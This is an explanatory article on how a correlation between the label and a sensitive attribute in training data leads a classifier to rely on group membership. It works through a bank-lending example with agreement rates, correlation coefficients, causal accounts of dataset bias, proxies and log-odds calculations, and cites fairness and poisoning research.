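# How a correlation between the label and a sensitive attribute in training data leads a classifier to confuse the two

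## What does it mean for the label and a sensitive attribute to be correlated in training data?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, and it is trained on examples whose categories are already recorded. Banks, for example, use classifiers to screen loan applications. The training examples usually contain patterns that nobody meant to teach. If men make up a larger share of the good borrowers on file than of the bad ones, being a man is correlated with being a good borrower in that data, and the classifier may use sex as a sign of creditworthiness. In the worst case, it sorts people by sex while the bank believes it is sorting them by creditworthiness.

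A binary classifier takes a set of features X (income, employment history, past repayments) and predicts a label Y, which is 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Its prediction is written Ŷ. The sensitive attribute S records membership of a social group, such as a sex or race, and is also 1 or 0. Real groups rarely divide so neatly, but using two values simplifies the arithmetic. The classifier does not receive S, which is common in practice. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* that some laws forbid companies to collect such data, and that privacy standards discourage it elsewhere.

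Suppose a bank trains a classifier on 500 past applicants, half of them men (S = 1) and half women (S = 0). Its loan officers judged half of the 500 creditworthy (Y = 1) and half not (Y = 0).

| | Men (S = 1) | Women (S = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy (Y = 1) | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Not creditworthy (Y = 0) | 25 | 225 | 250 |
| Total | 250 | 250 | 500 |

The agreement rate, Pr(Y = S), is the share of examples in which the label and the sensitive attribute are coded with the same number. This happens for a creditworthy man (1 and 1) and for an uncreditworthy woman (0 and 0). Here the codes match in 450 of the 500 examples, so the agreement rate is 0.9.

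Those 450 are the aligned examples, and the other 50, the uncreditworthy men and the creditworthy women, are the conflicting ones. The terms come from research on image classifiers. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) call an example bias-aligned if a rule that looks only at the unintended attribute would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting if the rule would misclassify it. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) still use these terms in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*. Conflicting examples matter far more than their number suggests, because they are the only ones in the file for which "creditworthy" and "male" are not both true or both false.

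Three further quantities describe how a classifier treats the groups. The acceptance rate of a group is the share of its members who get the positive prediction, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = s). Demographic disparity is the acceptance rate of group S = 1 minus that of group S = 0, so it ranges from −1 to +1 and is 0 when the rates are equal. True positive rate disparity is the same difference among only the people whose true label is 1. In the bank's case, the difference is between creditworthy men and creditworthy women.

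All three describe predictions, and the table holds only labels, but the first two can be calculated for labels as well. The loan officers approved 225 of 250 men, a rate of 0.9, and 25 of 250 women, a rate of 0.1, so the gap is 0.8. A classifier that reproduced every label would have the same acceptance rates and a demographic disparity of 0.8. Its true positive rate would be 1 in both groups, so its true positive rate disparity would be 0.

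### From agreement rate to correlation

The usual measure of how strongly two variables go together is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 through 0 (no linear link) to +1. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, use it for exactly this purpose. For two binary variables it takes the form

ρ = (Pr(Y=1, S=1) · Pr(Y=0, S=0) − Pr(Y=1, S=0) · Pr(Y=0, S=1)) / √(Pr(Y=1) · Pr(Y=0) · Pr(S=1) · Pr(S=0))

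The numerator is the product of the two aligned cells minus the product of the two conflicting cells. For the bank, this is 0.45 × 0.45 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.2. The four totals in the denominator are all 0.5, so the square root of their product is 0.25 and the coefficient is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8.

The correlation is simpler to calculate when both margins (the row totals and the column totals) are even, so that the aligned and conflicting examples each split equally between their two cells. If p is the agreement rate, each aligned cell holds p/2 of the examples and each conflicting cell holds (1 − p)/2. The numerator becomes (p² − (1 − p)²)/4, which simplifies to (2p − 1)/4, and dividing by 1/4 leaves ρ = 2p − 1. An agreement rate of 0.5 means no correlation, 0.9 means a correlation of 0.8, and 1 means complete correlation. A rate near 0 means a strong negative correlation. One of the training sets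 in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), drawn from a collection of celebrity photographs, has 25 images in each of the two cells where the codes match and 4,975 in each of the other two. Its agreement rate is 0.005 and its correlation is −0.99. Swapping which group gets the code 1 would change the correlation to +0.99 with the same images.

The coefficient of 0.8 also equals the gap between the two groups' approval rates. Roh and colleagues prove that the correlation is proportional to this gap when the margins are fixed, and the constant of proportionality is 1 when the margins are even.

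When the margins are uneven, the agreement rate can be high even if the label and the sensitive attribute are almost uncorrelated. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) studies tables of the same shape to compare two raters who classify the same cases. Two of its tables have an agreement rate of 0.90. Scaled up to 500 loan applicants, one would contain 450 creditworthy men, 25 uncreditworthy men, 25 creditworthy women and no uncreditworthy women. Every woman is creditworthy, compared with 95% of the men, so the correlation is −0.05. The other table would have 425 creditworthy men and 25 people in each remaining cell, which gives a correlation of 0.44. (The paper reports kappa, a chance-corrected measure that equals the correlation coefficient when the two margins match, as they do in both tables.) The agreement rate is high in the first table because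 nearly everyone is a man and nearly everyone is creditworthy.

The effect also appears in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 dogs' eyes. Kappa was 0.18 because almost all the eyes fell into one category. When the researchers rebalanced the categories without changing the number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

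The label and the sensitive attribute can also be correlated when their agreement rate is 0.50. One example is Adult, a dataset from a 1994 US census survey that is widely used in fairness research. Its label is whether a person earns more than $50,000. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), 68% of the people in the dataset are men, and 31.25% of the men and 11.36% of the women have the positive label. These figures give an agreement rate of 0.50, which would mean no correlation if the margins were even, but the correlation is about 0.21. Reports of Pr(Y = S) for real datasets should therefore include the margins, except when Pr(Y = S) = 1 and both groups are present, since the correlation is then 1 whatever the margins.

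### Correlation, absorption and conflation

The correlation described so far is a property of the training records. Whether the classifier learns it depends first on how training works.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the classifier to make its average error over the training examples as small as possible. As *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes, the unintended attribute plays no part in that objective, so the objective doesn't penalise a rule for relying on the attribute. The bank's 500 applicants count equally, so the 50 conflicting applicants together count for a tenth of the average. A rule that accepts every man and rejects every woman makes 50 mistakes. If the best available rule based on income and repayment history alone makes 75, ERM favours the rule based on sex. A rule that uses both kinds of information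 may do better than either.

Absorption is the classifier's use of information about the attribute as partial evidence for the label. For example, suppose a woman's financial record is three times as common among creditworthy applicants as among uncreditworthy ones, that this ratio is the same for men and women, and that her other features reveal her sex. In the training table, the odds that a woman is creditworthy are 25 to 225, or 1 to 9. Her record triples them to 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25, so a classifier that accepts anyone above 0.5 rejects her. A man with the same record starts at 9 to 1 and ends at 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96, so he is accepted. If sex and creditworthiness were unrelated and half of all applicants were creditworthy, both applicants would have a probability of 0.75 and get the loan.

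The financial record still affects the decision here, so a woman is accepted despite the table if her record is more than nine times as common among creditworthy applicants as among the others. Conflation is the limit at which the classifier in effect predicts the attribute instead of the label, and no woman is accepted, however good her record. Training sets without any conflicting examples push a classifier toward this limit. *BiasEdit* (2026), a study of image classifiers, tested that case and reports that existing methods scored very highly on aligned images but failed to learn the intended distinction.

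The same correlation in training data can affect classifiers differently. Nam and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits, 99% of which showed each digit in its own colour. A network trained to name the digit got only 50% right on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, against 96% for one trained on images without the correlation. A network trained to name the colour, from the same correlated images, got 99.97%. The correlation was identical in both runs but did serious damage in only one, so a high ρ indicates a risk in the dataset but does not show how a particular classifier has been affected. For a classifier to confuse the label with the group, the features must also reveal the group. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) shows that a model cannot learn a separate rule for each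 group if it cannot use its inputs to distinguish them.

Fabris and colleagues argue that varying Pr(Y = S) in the training set imposes a spurious correlation (one that does not hold where the classifier will be used), which the classifier may learn. When Pr(Y = S) is close to 1, the classifier "can confound the concepts behind S and Y", and they expect the two groups' acceptance rates to shift unevenly as a result. This is their rationale for one of several experiments in a study mainly about estimating demographic disparity when S is missing. They expect this mechanism, but the experiment does not isolate it.

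### Why the choice of test set matters

Developers normally check a classifier on examples held back from training. If they split one file at random, the held-back part has the same correlation as the rest, and a classifier that relies on the correlation will do well on it. The correlation may be different in the deployment population, the people on whom the bank will use the classifier. Roh and colleagues call a difference in ρ between two sets of data a correlation shift.

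In the simplest deployment population, all four cells are the same size, so creditworthiness and gender are uncorrelated. We can compare two extreme classifiers on this population. The label rule predicts creditworthiness without error, and the group rule accepts all men and rejects all women. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy in the cell where it is least accurate.

| | Label rule, test set like training set | Group rule, test set like training set | Label rule, deployment population | Group rule, deployment population |
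|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Acceptance rate, men | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Acceptance rate, women | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Demographic disparity | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| True positive rate disparity | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The group rule is 90% accurate on a test set drawn from the same distribution as the training set, but no better than chance in deployment. Demographic disparity barely distinguishes the two rules on the first test set (0.8 against 1.0) because the labels themselves differ so much between the groups. On test data from deployment, it separates the rules completely.

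Researchers therefore tend to build the second kind of test set. Nam and colleagues used evaluation sets with the same number of examples for every combination of target and unintended attribute. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* compares a model trained on the skewed photographs with one trained on a roughly balanced set, and scores both by worst-group accuracy on balanced test data. A bank that has only its own old files is at a disadvantage, but true positive rate disparity and worst-group accuracy still reveal the group rule on the skewed test set, provided the bank knows each applicant's sex and the set includes enough creditworthy women for a reliable estimate. A sample of 500 like the one above would include 25 creditworthy women.

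## Where does the correlation come from, and when is it spurious?

The bank's table, with its 225 creditworthy men and 25 creditworthy women, could have come about in at least four ways. The bank may have kept an unrepresentative selection of records. Its loan officers may have judged women more harshly than men. The men may really have been better borrowers. Or someone may have tampered with the file. A classifier could learn much the same rule in all four cases, but the bank should respond differently to each. If the men were better borrowers, it is debatable whether anything needs correcting.

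### Four origins

Selective sampling occurs when a record's chance of entering the dataset depends on both the group and the outcome. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that predicts biopsy results from images of skin lesions. Patients appear in the training data only if they reach a dermatology clinic, and access to clinics differs by race. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 lesions are malignant in each of two racial groups. In the group with good access, all 1,000 patients reach the clinic, and 10% of the recorded lesions are malignant. In the group with poor access, people go only when a lesion looks alarming, so the clinic sees 80 of the 100 malignant lesions and 320 of the 900 harmless ones. In that group, 20% of the recorded lesions are malignant, so race predicts malignancy in the training data even though every diagnosis is correct.

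Chance can also produce a smaller spurious correlation, and Ye and colleagues list sampling noise among the sources. If sex and creditworthiness were unrelated among all applicants, about one in twenty random samples of 500 applicants would still have a correlation beyond ±0.09. For samples of 50, the threshold is ±0.28. Chance therefore can't plausibly explain a correlation of 0.8 in 500 records.

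Labels are often distorted because a developer wants to predict something that nobody recorded, and so trains the classifier on a similar quantity that was recorded. Fabris and colleagues cite an algorithm used across the US that estimated patients' health needs from spending on their care. Spending differed by race among equally sick patients, so the algorithm systematically underestimated the needs of African-American patients.

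Sometimes the groups really differ. Older people get Alzheimer's disease more often than younger people, so age and diagnosis are correlated in any representative collection of brain scans, and will also be correlated in the hospital that uses the classifier. *No Fair Lunch* treats age as information that the classifier should use. If a scan doesn't reveal the patient's age well enough, the hospital may need to supply it separately.

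Tampering with training data, called poisoning, is the only one of the four that requires intent. Earlier work mostly studied how poisoning reduces accuracy. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) showed that an attacker could instead create disparities between groups, even without full access to the target classifier.

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, measured the effect of deliberately adding false records to training data. They trained four common types of classifier on three public datasets, on credit, drug use and reoffending, with gender as the sensitive attribute. When they added as many false records as there were real ones, the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates grew in all twelve combinations of dataset and classifier, by 0.11 to 0.79. They define the worst possible outcome as a classifier whose prediction always equals the sensitive attribute.

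These effects are large, but doubling the size of a file is a drastic intervention. It also lowered accuracy by more than 18 percentage points in eleven of the twelve combinations, and by 4 points in the twelfth, where the gap grew least. A developer with clean test data would probably have noticed something wrong in most cases. The classifiers also received gender as an input, unlike the bank's.

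A medical study suggests that tampering with labels can be hard to spot. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) altered the training labels of one demographic group at a time in a collection of 26,684 chest X-rays. The resulting classifiers missed pneumonia more often in the targeted group, but the researchers report that overall performance did not suffer. When they targeted women or men, the bias also appeared on X-rays from two other collections. The claim about overall performance is most plausible for small groups, because the overall rate of missed cases is a weighted average of the groups' rates. If a classifier starts missing most of the pneumonia in women, the overall rate has to rise noticeably.

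### One table, two repairs

Lost records and false labels can produce the same table of Y and S. In the left half of the table below, 900 people applied to the bank, creditworthiness was unrelated to sex, and the bank lost 400 of the files. In the right half, 500 people applied and the bank kept every file, but the loan officers recorded 100 uncreditworthy men as creditworthy and 100 creditworthy women as uncreditworthy.

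| | Lost records: all applicants | Lost records: files kept | False labels: true status | False labels: recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy men | 225 | 225 | 125 | 225 |
| Uncreditworthy men | 225 | 25 | 125 | 25 |
| Creditworthy women | 225 | 25 | 125 | 25 |
| Uncreditworthy women | 225 | 225 | 125 | 225 |

The agreement rate is 0.9 and the correlation is 0.8 in both files. If the bank lost records at random within each cell, the 25 creditworthy women in the file are a fair sample of the 225 who applied. Counting each of these women and each of the 25 uncreditworthy men nine times restores the balance of the applicant population.

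The same weights would also balance the file with false labels, but they would not correct any of its 200 errors. How much that matters depends on how the officers went wrong. If they misjudged 100 creditworthy women and 100 uncreditworthy men at random, a classifier trained on the weighted file could still draw the line between accepting and rejecting in the right place. But its probabilities would be off, and even a woman with a flawless record could not score above 0.69. If the officers had instead marked down women who worked part-time, the classifier would learn to reject those women. The weights wouldn't prevent that, so the bank would need someone to judge the applications again.

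Theory and experiment both suggest that the type of fault in the training data affects which fairness methods work, though some methods can work even when a developer misidentifies the fault. Blum and Stangl modelled missing records and flipped labels as separate faults. They proved that when records are missing, a developer can recover the best classifier for unbiased data by requiring equal true positive rates in the two groups, but not by requiring equal acceptance rates. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, used this model and injected each fault into real training sets. Many standard fairness methods performed much worse, but a few, including a simple weighting scheme, held up under both faults. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers still don't understand well which methods work in which circumstances,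 and proposes matching the method to the type of bias.

It is not always clear which type a dataset has. Fabris and colleagues, who impose the correlation both ways in their experiments, point out that researchers have modelled arrest records as either. Police forces spread their resources unevenly between neighbourhoods, and people who feel oppressed by the police cooperate with them less. Researchers can treat the resulting arrest records as a skewed sample of all offences, or as data that cover everybody but mislabel offenders whom the police never caught.

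### A causal account of dataset bias

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes all these cases with causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Z is the true condition, such as a disease, which nobody observes directly. The label Y is a possibly faulty record of Z. The paper uses A for the sensitive attribute, but S works equally well.

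The main step in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is to split the classifier's input X into two parts. X_Z contains the features that the condition causes, and X_S contains the features that the attribute causes. In the paper's example of skin lesion images with race as the attribute, X_Z might be the pixels that make up the lesion, and X_S the pigmentation of the skin.

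In an unbiased dataset, the diagram has only three arrows: from Z to X_Z, from Z to Y, and from S to X_S. Nothing connects the attribute to the label, so the data satisfy the no-bias criterion:

P(Y | X_Z) = P(Y | X_Z, X_S) for all values of Y, X_Z and X_S

Under this criterion, once we know the features that the condition causes, the features that the attribute causes add no information about the label. The bank's data fail this test because a woman had a 0.25 probability of being creditworthy and a man with the same financial record had a 0.96 probability, although the criterion requires the two to be equal. The criterion applies only to the data, so a badly trained classifier can still perform worse for one group than another after learning from unbiased data.

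A link between S and any of the other three variables (X_Z, Z or Y) can violate the criterion. Each link has its own name and formal condition.

- In a presentation disparity, the same condition looks different in different groups: P(X_Z | Z, S = 1) ≠ P(X_Z | Z, S = 0).
- In a prevalence disparity, the condition is more common in one group: P(Z | S = 1) ≠ P(Z | S = 0).
- In an annotation disparity, people with the same condition get different labels: P(Y | Z, S = 1) ≠ P(Y | Z, S = 0).

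The correlation may come from a direct cause or from selection, as at the dermatology clinic. *No Fair Lunch* gives two medical examples of each disparity, one in which the correlation seems legitimate and one in which it does not. These examples are illustrations, not measured cases.

| Disparity | Unfair example | Fair example |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Referral policies differ by region, so patients have their ultrasound scans at different stages of disease | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs |
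| Prevalence | Unequal access to clinics distorts the recorded rates of skin disease by race | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people |
| Annotation | A language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in one language than in another | Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis |

Of the bank's four possible explanations, lost records and a real difference in creditworthiness both create prevalence disparities, while harsh loan officers create an annotation disparity. The fourth, tampering, can look like any of the other three, depending on what the attacker changes.

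Presentation disparities, by contrast, need not appear in the table of Y and S. Suppose that half the patients in each of two regions have a disease, but one region scans them late and the other early. The correlation between region and disease is zero. But a small abnormality is weaker evidence of disease in the region that scans late, because real disease would have grown larger by then. A classifier that can tell the regions apart can therefore use that information to predict disease more accurately.

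Conversely, if a scan always settled the diagnosis, knowing the patient's age wouldn't improve the prediction, however strongly age and disease were correlated. An agreement rate of 0.5 therefore doesn't guarantee an unbiased dataset, and a high rate doesn't always mean that the attribute helps with prediction.

The recommended repairs also vary. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues consider ordinary training suitable for all three fair examples. For an unfair prevalence disparity, they suggest collecting more data or rebalancing the existing data. Unfair annotation usually requires relabelling under one consistent policy, unless the developer can make strong assumptions about the errors. They doubt that there is a general fix for unfair presentation disparities other than better data, although later experiments by some of the same researchers found that removing group information from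 a model helped mainly with these disparities.

### What counts as a spurious correlation?

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises from coincidence or a common cause rather than from one variable causing the other. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the literature and found very few papers that relied on a causal definition. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not hold for new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it would do harm.

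These standards can conflict. Bell and Wang point out that the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but someone without a tide table could still predict the tides reasonably well from the moonlight. Likewise, a link between sex and loan repayment could generalise to next year's applicants, and a bank that used it might still be treating women unjustly.

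The different definitions reflect a disagreement about group differences in the labels. Some researchers treat any such difference as a bias to remove, and they typically require equal acceptance rates. One assumption that supports this requirement, called "We're All Equal", is that the groups do not differ in the quality the label is meant to measure, so any gap in the labels is measurement error. There are good reasons for this view. Nobody observes creditworthiness, criminality or medical need directly. Developers have only the records of banks, police forces and insurers, and the spending and arrest data give reason to distrust those records. A developer who wrongly trusts them will also help to perpetuate the error, since the classifier's decisions shape the next set of records.

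The assumption is much less attractive for Alzheimer's disease. If 20% of older patients and 2% of younger ones have it, a classifier that must flag 11% of each group will miss at least 9 of the 20 sick people in every 100 older patients, and wrongly flag at least 9 of every 100 younger ones. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* notes that methods of this kind often achieve equality by making performance worse for some or all groups, which is hard to accept in medical diagnosis.

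Others take the labels as true and the group difference as useful information. Doctors ask about age because it helps them reach the right diagnosis, and it can help a classifier in the same way. Jones and Glocker observe that removing information from a model can only worsen its performance, unless that information will stop being predictive in deployment. If the deployment population resembles the training data, a rule that uses the group difference will make fewer mistakes, which in medicine can include missed cancers.

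This reasoning depends entirely on the labels. The algorithm trained on health spending could have predicted spending perfectly, and scored well when tested on more spending data, while still underestimating the needs of African-American patients.

Jones and Glocker argue that a domain expert has to decide whether each causal path between the attribute and the label is fair. Given those judgments, the fairest model is the one that performs best on a dataset, possibly a hypothetical one, with all the unfair paths removed. In this sense, a correlation is spurious if it runs along a path that should not exist in the deployment population.

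This position is attractive mainly because it explains why the other two sound right in different cases. If every path is fair, the ideal dataset looks like the training data, and the developer should just aim for accuracy. If every path from the attribute to the condition or the label is unfair, the groups have equal rates in the ideal dataset, and a perfect classifier would accept them equally often. The conditional view also fits the medical examples better than either general rule. Its weakness is that it relies on a hypothetical setting. *No Fair Lunch* suggests imagining an unbiased deployment setting and asking whether the path would still exist, but people who disagree about what is fair will imagine different settings.

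### Can the data settle the question?

In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and Glocker argue that for any training dataset one can construct opposing causal models that fit the data equally well, and that the same classifier may be appropriate under one and inappropriate under another. The paper describes the fair and unfair examples in each of its pairs as "indistinguishable from observational data alone". Jones and Glocker also take from Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorems the point that no model can perform perfectly in every possible deployment setting. They conclude that every method for reducing bias, and every metric for measuring it, depends on causal and ethical assumptions.

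The bank can use its own file to test whether rival causal explanations fit the same data. The point about all possible settings matters little here, since a bank needs a classifier for only one population. Suppose that 75% of creditworthy applicants and 25% of uncreditworthy ones have a strong repayment record, whatever their sex. If the bank lost records at random, 25% of the women labelled uncreditworthy will have a strong record. If the officers mislabelled 100 creditworthy women at random, the figure will be 47%. The table of Y and S is the same under both explanations, but the features differ, so the bank could tell them apart.

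But it could do so only by assuming that a strong record is equally common among uncreditworthy men and uncreditworthy women. Without that assumption, the labels could be correct, and the 47% could arise because uncreditworthy women have strong records more often than uncreditworthy men do. That would be a presentation disparity. The 500 records can't rule it out, because lost records and a real difference between the sexes produce the same mix of strong and weak records in every cell.

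So the training data alone cannot identify the cause of a disparity, but background knowledge and new evidence can help. Jones and colleagues note in *No Fair Lunch* that statistical tests may be enough in fields where datasets share a known causal structure. Elsewhere, new evidence can narrow down the cause. The bank could check how many people originally applied, ask a second panel to judge a sample of the files, or lend to some of the women it would have rejected and see who repays. A health service could compare its clinic records with a population-wide cancer registry.

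The ethical part of the argument is harder to resolve. The bank might find that its records are complete and its labels accurate, and that women default more often because employers pay them less. The difference would then be real and would still be there next year. Two people could agree on these facts and still disagree about what the bank should do. Someone who wants the classifier to predict repayment as accurately as possible will want to keep the correlation, but someone who thinks women should not have worse access to credit because their employers discriminate against them will call it spurious.

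## How can a classifier absorb the correlation if it is never shown the attribute?

Suppose the bank deletes the column for sex before it trains its classifier. The remaining columns may still reveal much of what that column contained. Jones and Glocker write the probability that a person with inputs x has label y as a weighted average over the groups:

p(y | x) = Σₛ p(y | x, s) · p(s | x)

Here p(y | x, s) is the probability of the label for someone who has those inputs and belongs to group s, and p(s | x) is the probability that someone with those inputs belongs to group s. With the good financial record from the earlier example, these probabilities of being creditworthy were 0.96 for a man and 0.25 for a woman. If the application also mentions membership of a women's professional association, p(s | x) puts almost all the weight on women, and the average is close to 0.25. If nothing in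 the application except the record itself points to either sex, the average is 0.75 for men and women alike. (The weights are then 0.7 for men and 0.3 for women, because good records are more common among men in this file.)

The classifier doesn't have to carry out this calculation or contain anything that corresponds to "woman". ERM uses only inputs and labels. If most members of the association are labeled 0 in the training data, ERM will tend to give membership a negative weight. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 paper, shows that when the inputs identify the group almost with certainty, the best predictor without the attribute is nearly the same as the best predictor with it, so withholding S achieves almost nothing.

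### Proxies

A feature that correlates with the sensitive attribute is a proxy for it. Researchers call leaving the attribute out "fairness through unawareness", and Ceccon and colleagues consider it ineffective because proxies remain. Some proxies indicate the attribute on their own, like the first name on a CV, while others do so only in combination, like the pages in someone's browsing history.

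A proxy can also be something a bank has good reason to ask about. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a system that learns from twenty years of loans that people in one postcode often default. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing those applicants harms people of that origin, even though the training data don't record anyone's racial origin.

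The "relationship" field in the Adult census data is an extreme case, because its values "husband" and "wife" nearly reveal a person's sex. Fabris and colleagues removed this field before their experiments. They kept marital status in a dataset on credit card defaults, since being married does not reveal a person's sex.

Even so, a classifier that treats "husband" as a sign of high income may be relying on marital status rather than sex. According to Ceccon and colleagues' figures for Adult, 44.5% of married people earn more than $50,000, compared with 6.7% of the rest. The field could therefore help predict income even if husbands and wives earned the same.

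The values "husband" and "wife" reveal sex only for the people who have them. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, argues that average measures such as correlation can miss features that reveal an attribute for only some people, and proposes a test that looks for the most revealing values of each feature. The test uses a Bayes factor, which is how many times more common the values are among members of a group than among everyone else. Raising the probability of membership to 95% takes a Bayes factor of 19 if the group makes up half the population, but about 614 if it makes up 3%. A fixed cut-off of 95% would therefore rarely flag proxies for small groups, so Sharma uses a fixed cut-off for the Bayes factor instead.

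This test examines one feature at a time, so it can miss weak proxies that predict the attribute well in combination. Suppose each of ten features points to one sex or the other with a Bayes factor of 1.5, and the features are independent within each sex. With equal numbers of men and women, a single feature moves the probability that an applicant is a man from 0.5 to only 0.6 or 0.4. But if seven features point to a man and three to a woman, the probability is 0.84, and if all ten point to a man, it is 0.98. Ceccon and colleagues capture such combinations by training a second classifier to predict the attribute from all the inputs.

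### How large is the effect?

The size of the effect depends on how strongly the label and the attribute are correlated and how clearly the inputs reveal the attribute. In a simple model of how these combine, half the applicants are creditworthy, half are men, and the agreement rate is p. One feature, T, depends only on the label, like an ideal repayment record. The other features, G, depend only on sex.

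It helps to work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and the bank accepts anyone above that. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves that if T and G are independent among people with the same label, their contributions add:

log-odds(Y = 1 | T, G) = log-odds(Y = 1 | T) + log-odds(Y = 1 | G) − log-odds(Y = 1)

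The last term is 0 because half the applicants are creditworthy. The term for G is therefore a fixed amount that an applicant's group features add to or subtract from the score, whatever the repayment record.

If G reveals sex with certainty, this term depends only on p, the share of men who are creditworthy. It raises every man's log-odds by log(p/(1 − p)) and lowers every woman's by the same amount. At an agreement rate of 0.9, the shift is log 9, or 2.20. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) also assumes that each example reveals its attribute, and uses the frequency of each combination of label and attribute. For the bank's men, those frequencies give log(0.45/0.05), also 2.20.

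Usually the inputs give only a probability. Let q be the probability, based on G alone, that the applicant is a man. The applicant may be a man, who is creditworthy with probability p, or a woman, who is creditworthy with probability 1 − p. Adding the two possibilities gives

P(Y = 1 | G) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

P(Y = 0 | G) = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q)

and the shift is the logarithm of their ratio:

log{[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)]}

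With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, this is log(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. The applicant with the good financial record has a 0.81 probability of being creditworthy, instead of 0.75. If the other features are equally weak evidence that the applicant is a woman, the probability is 0.68. Both applicants get the loan, but a woman with the same record would be refused if her application made her sex obvious.

| Agreement rate | Shift at q = 0.6 | Shift at q = 0.8 | Shift at q = 0.95 | Shift at q = 1 |
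|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 1.82 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 2.77 | 4.60 |

If we replace p with the correlation ρ = 2p − 1, the shift becomes log[(1 + ρ(2q − 1)) / (1 − ρ(2q − 1))], which depends only on the product of ρ and 2q − 1. The shift is small if either factor is close to zero. At q = 0.6, the shift could not exceed 0.41 even if every man in the file were creditworthy and every woman were not.

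This may help to explain a result of Ceccon and colleagues, who injected several kinds of bias into the training data of seven datasets and tested the classifiers on unbiased data. Combinations of proxies and biased labels could do far more damage than a shortage of examples from the disadvantaged group. To bias the labels, they changed positive labels to negative in that group, which strengthens the correlation between the label and the group. The proxies make the group easier to recognise.

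Real features rarely divide as neatly as T and G. A postcode, for example, may be evidence of both income and race, and its effect then can't be split into one term for each.

### Absorption as the optimal response

The same model shows why ordinary training rewards a classifier for absorbing the correlation. Suppose the repayment record is a normally distributed score t with variance 1 and a mean of +1 among creditworthy applicants and −1 among the others. The ratio of the two densities at t is e²ᵗ, so the score adds 2t to the log-odds that an applicant is creditworthy.

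If the inputs contain nothing about sex, the best rule is to accept everyone with a score t above 0, which is right for 84% of applicants. If the inputs reveal sex and the agreement rate is 0.9, the best rule accepts a man when 2t + 2.20 is above 0 and a woman when 2t − 2.20 is above 0. This moves the cut-off to −1.10 for men and +1.10 for women. A later section covers the effect on each group's acceptance rate.

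| Accuracy | Single cut-off at 0 | Cut-offs at −1.10 and +1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned applicants | 84% | 98% |
| Conflicting applicants | 84% | 46% |
| Data like the training set (90% aligned) | 84% | 93% |
| Label and sex independent (50% aligned) | 84% | 72% |

No rule based on these inputs can be more than 93% accurate on data like the training set, so absorbing the correlation is optimal there and doesn't depend on a fault in the training procedure. Collecting more records from the same source would only help the classifier find the two cut-offs more precisely. When the bank deploys the classifier, the separate cut-offs are more accurate than the single one as long as at least about 73% of the people it is used on are aligned.

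Weak proxies raise or lower accuracy much less. If a single clue gives half the applicants a q of 0.6 and the other half a q of 0.4, the best cut-offs are −0.16 and +0.16. Accuracy is then 84.4% on data like the training set and 83.8% where label and sex are independent, compared with 84.1% for the single cut-off.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, prove a similar result for two labels, each with its own normally distributed features. The best classifier for one label gives weight to the other label's features unless the labels agree exactly half the time. They study networks that learn two tasks at once, but the mathematics is the same if the second label is a person's sex.

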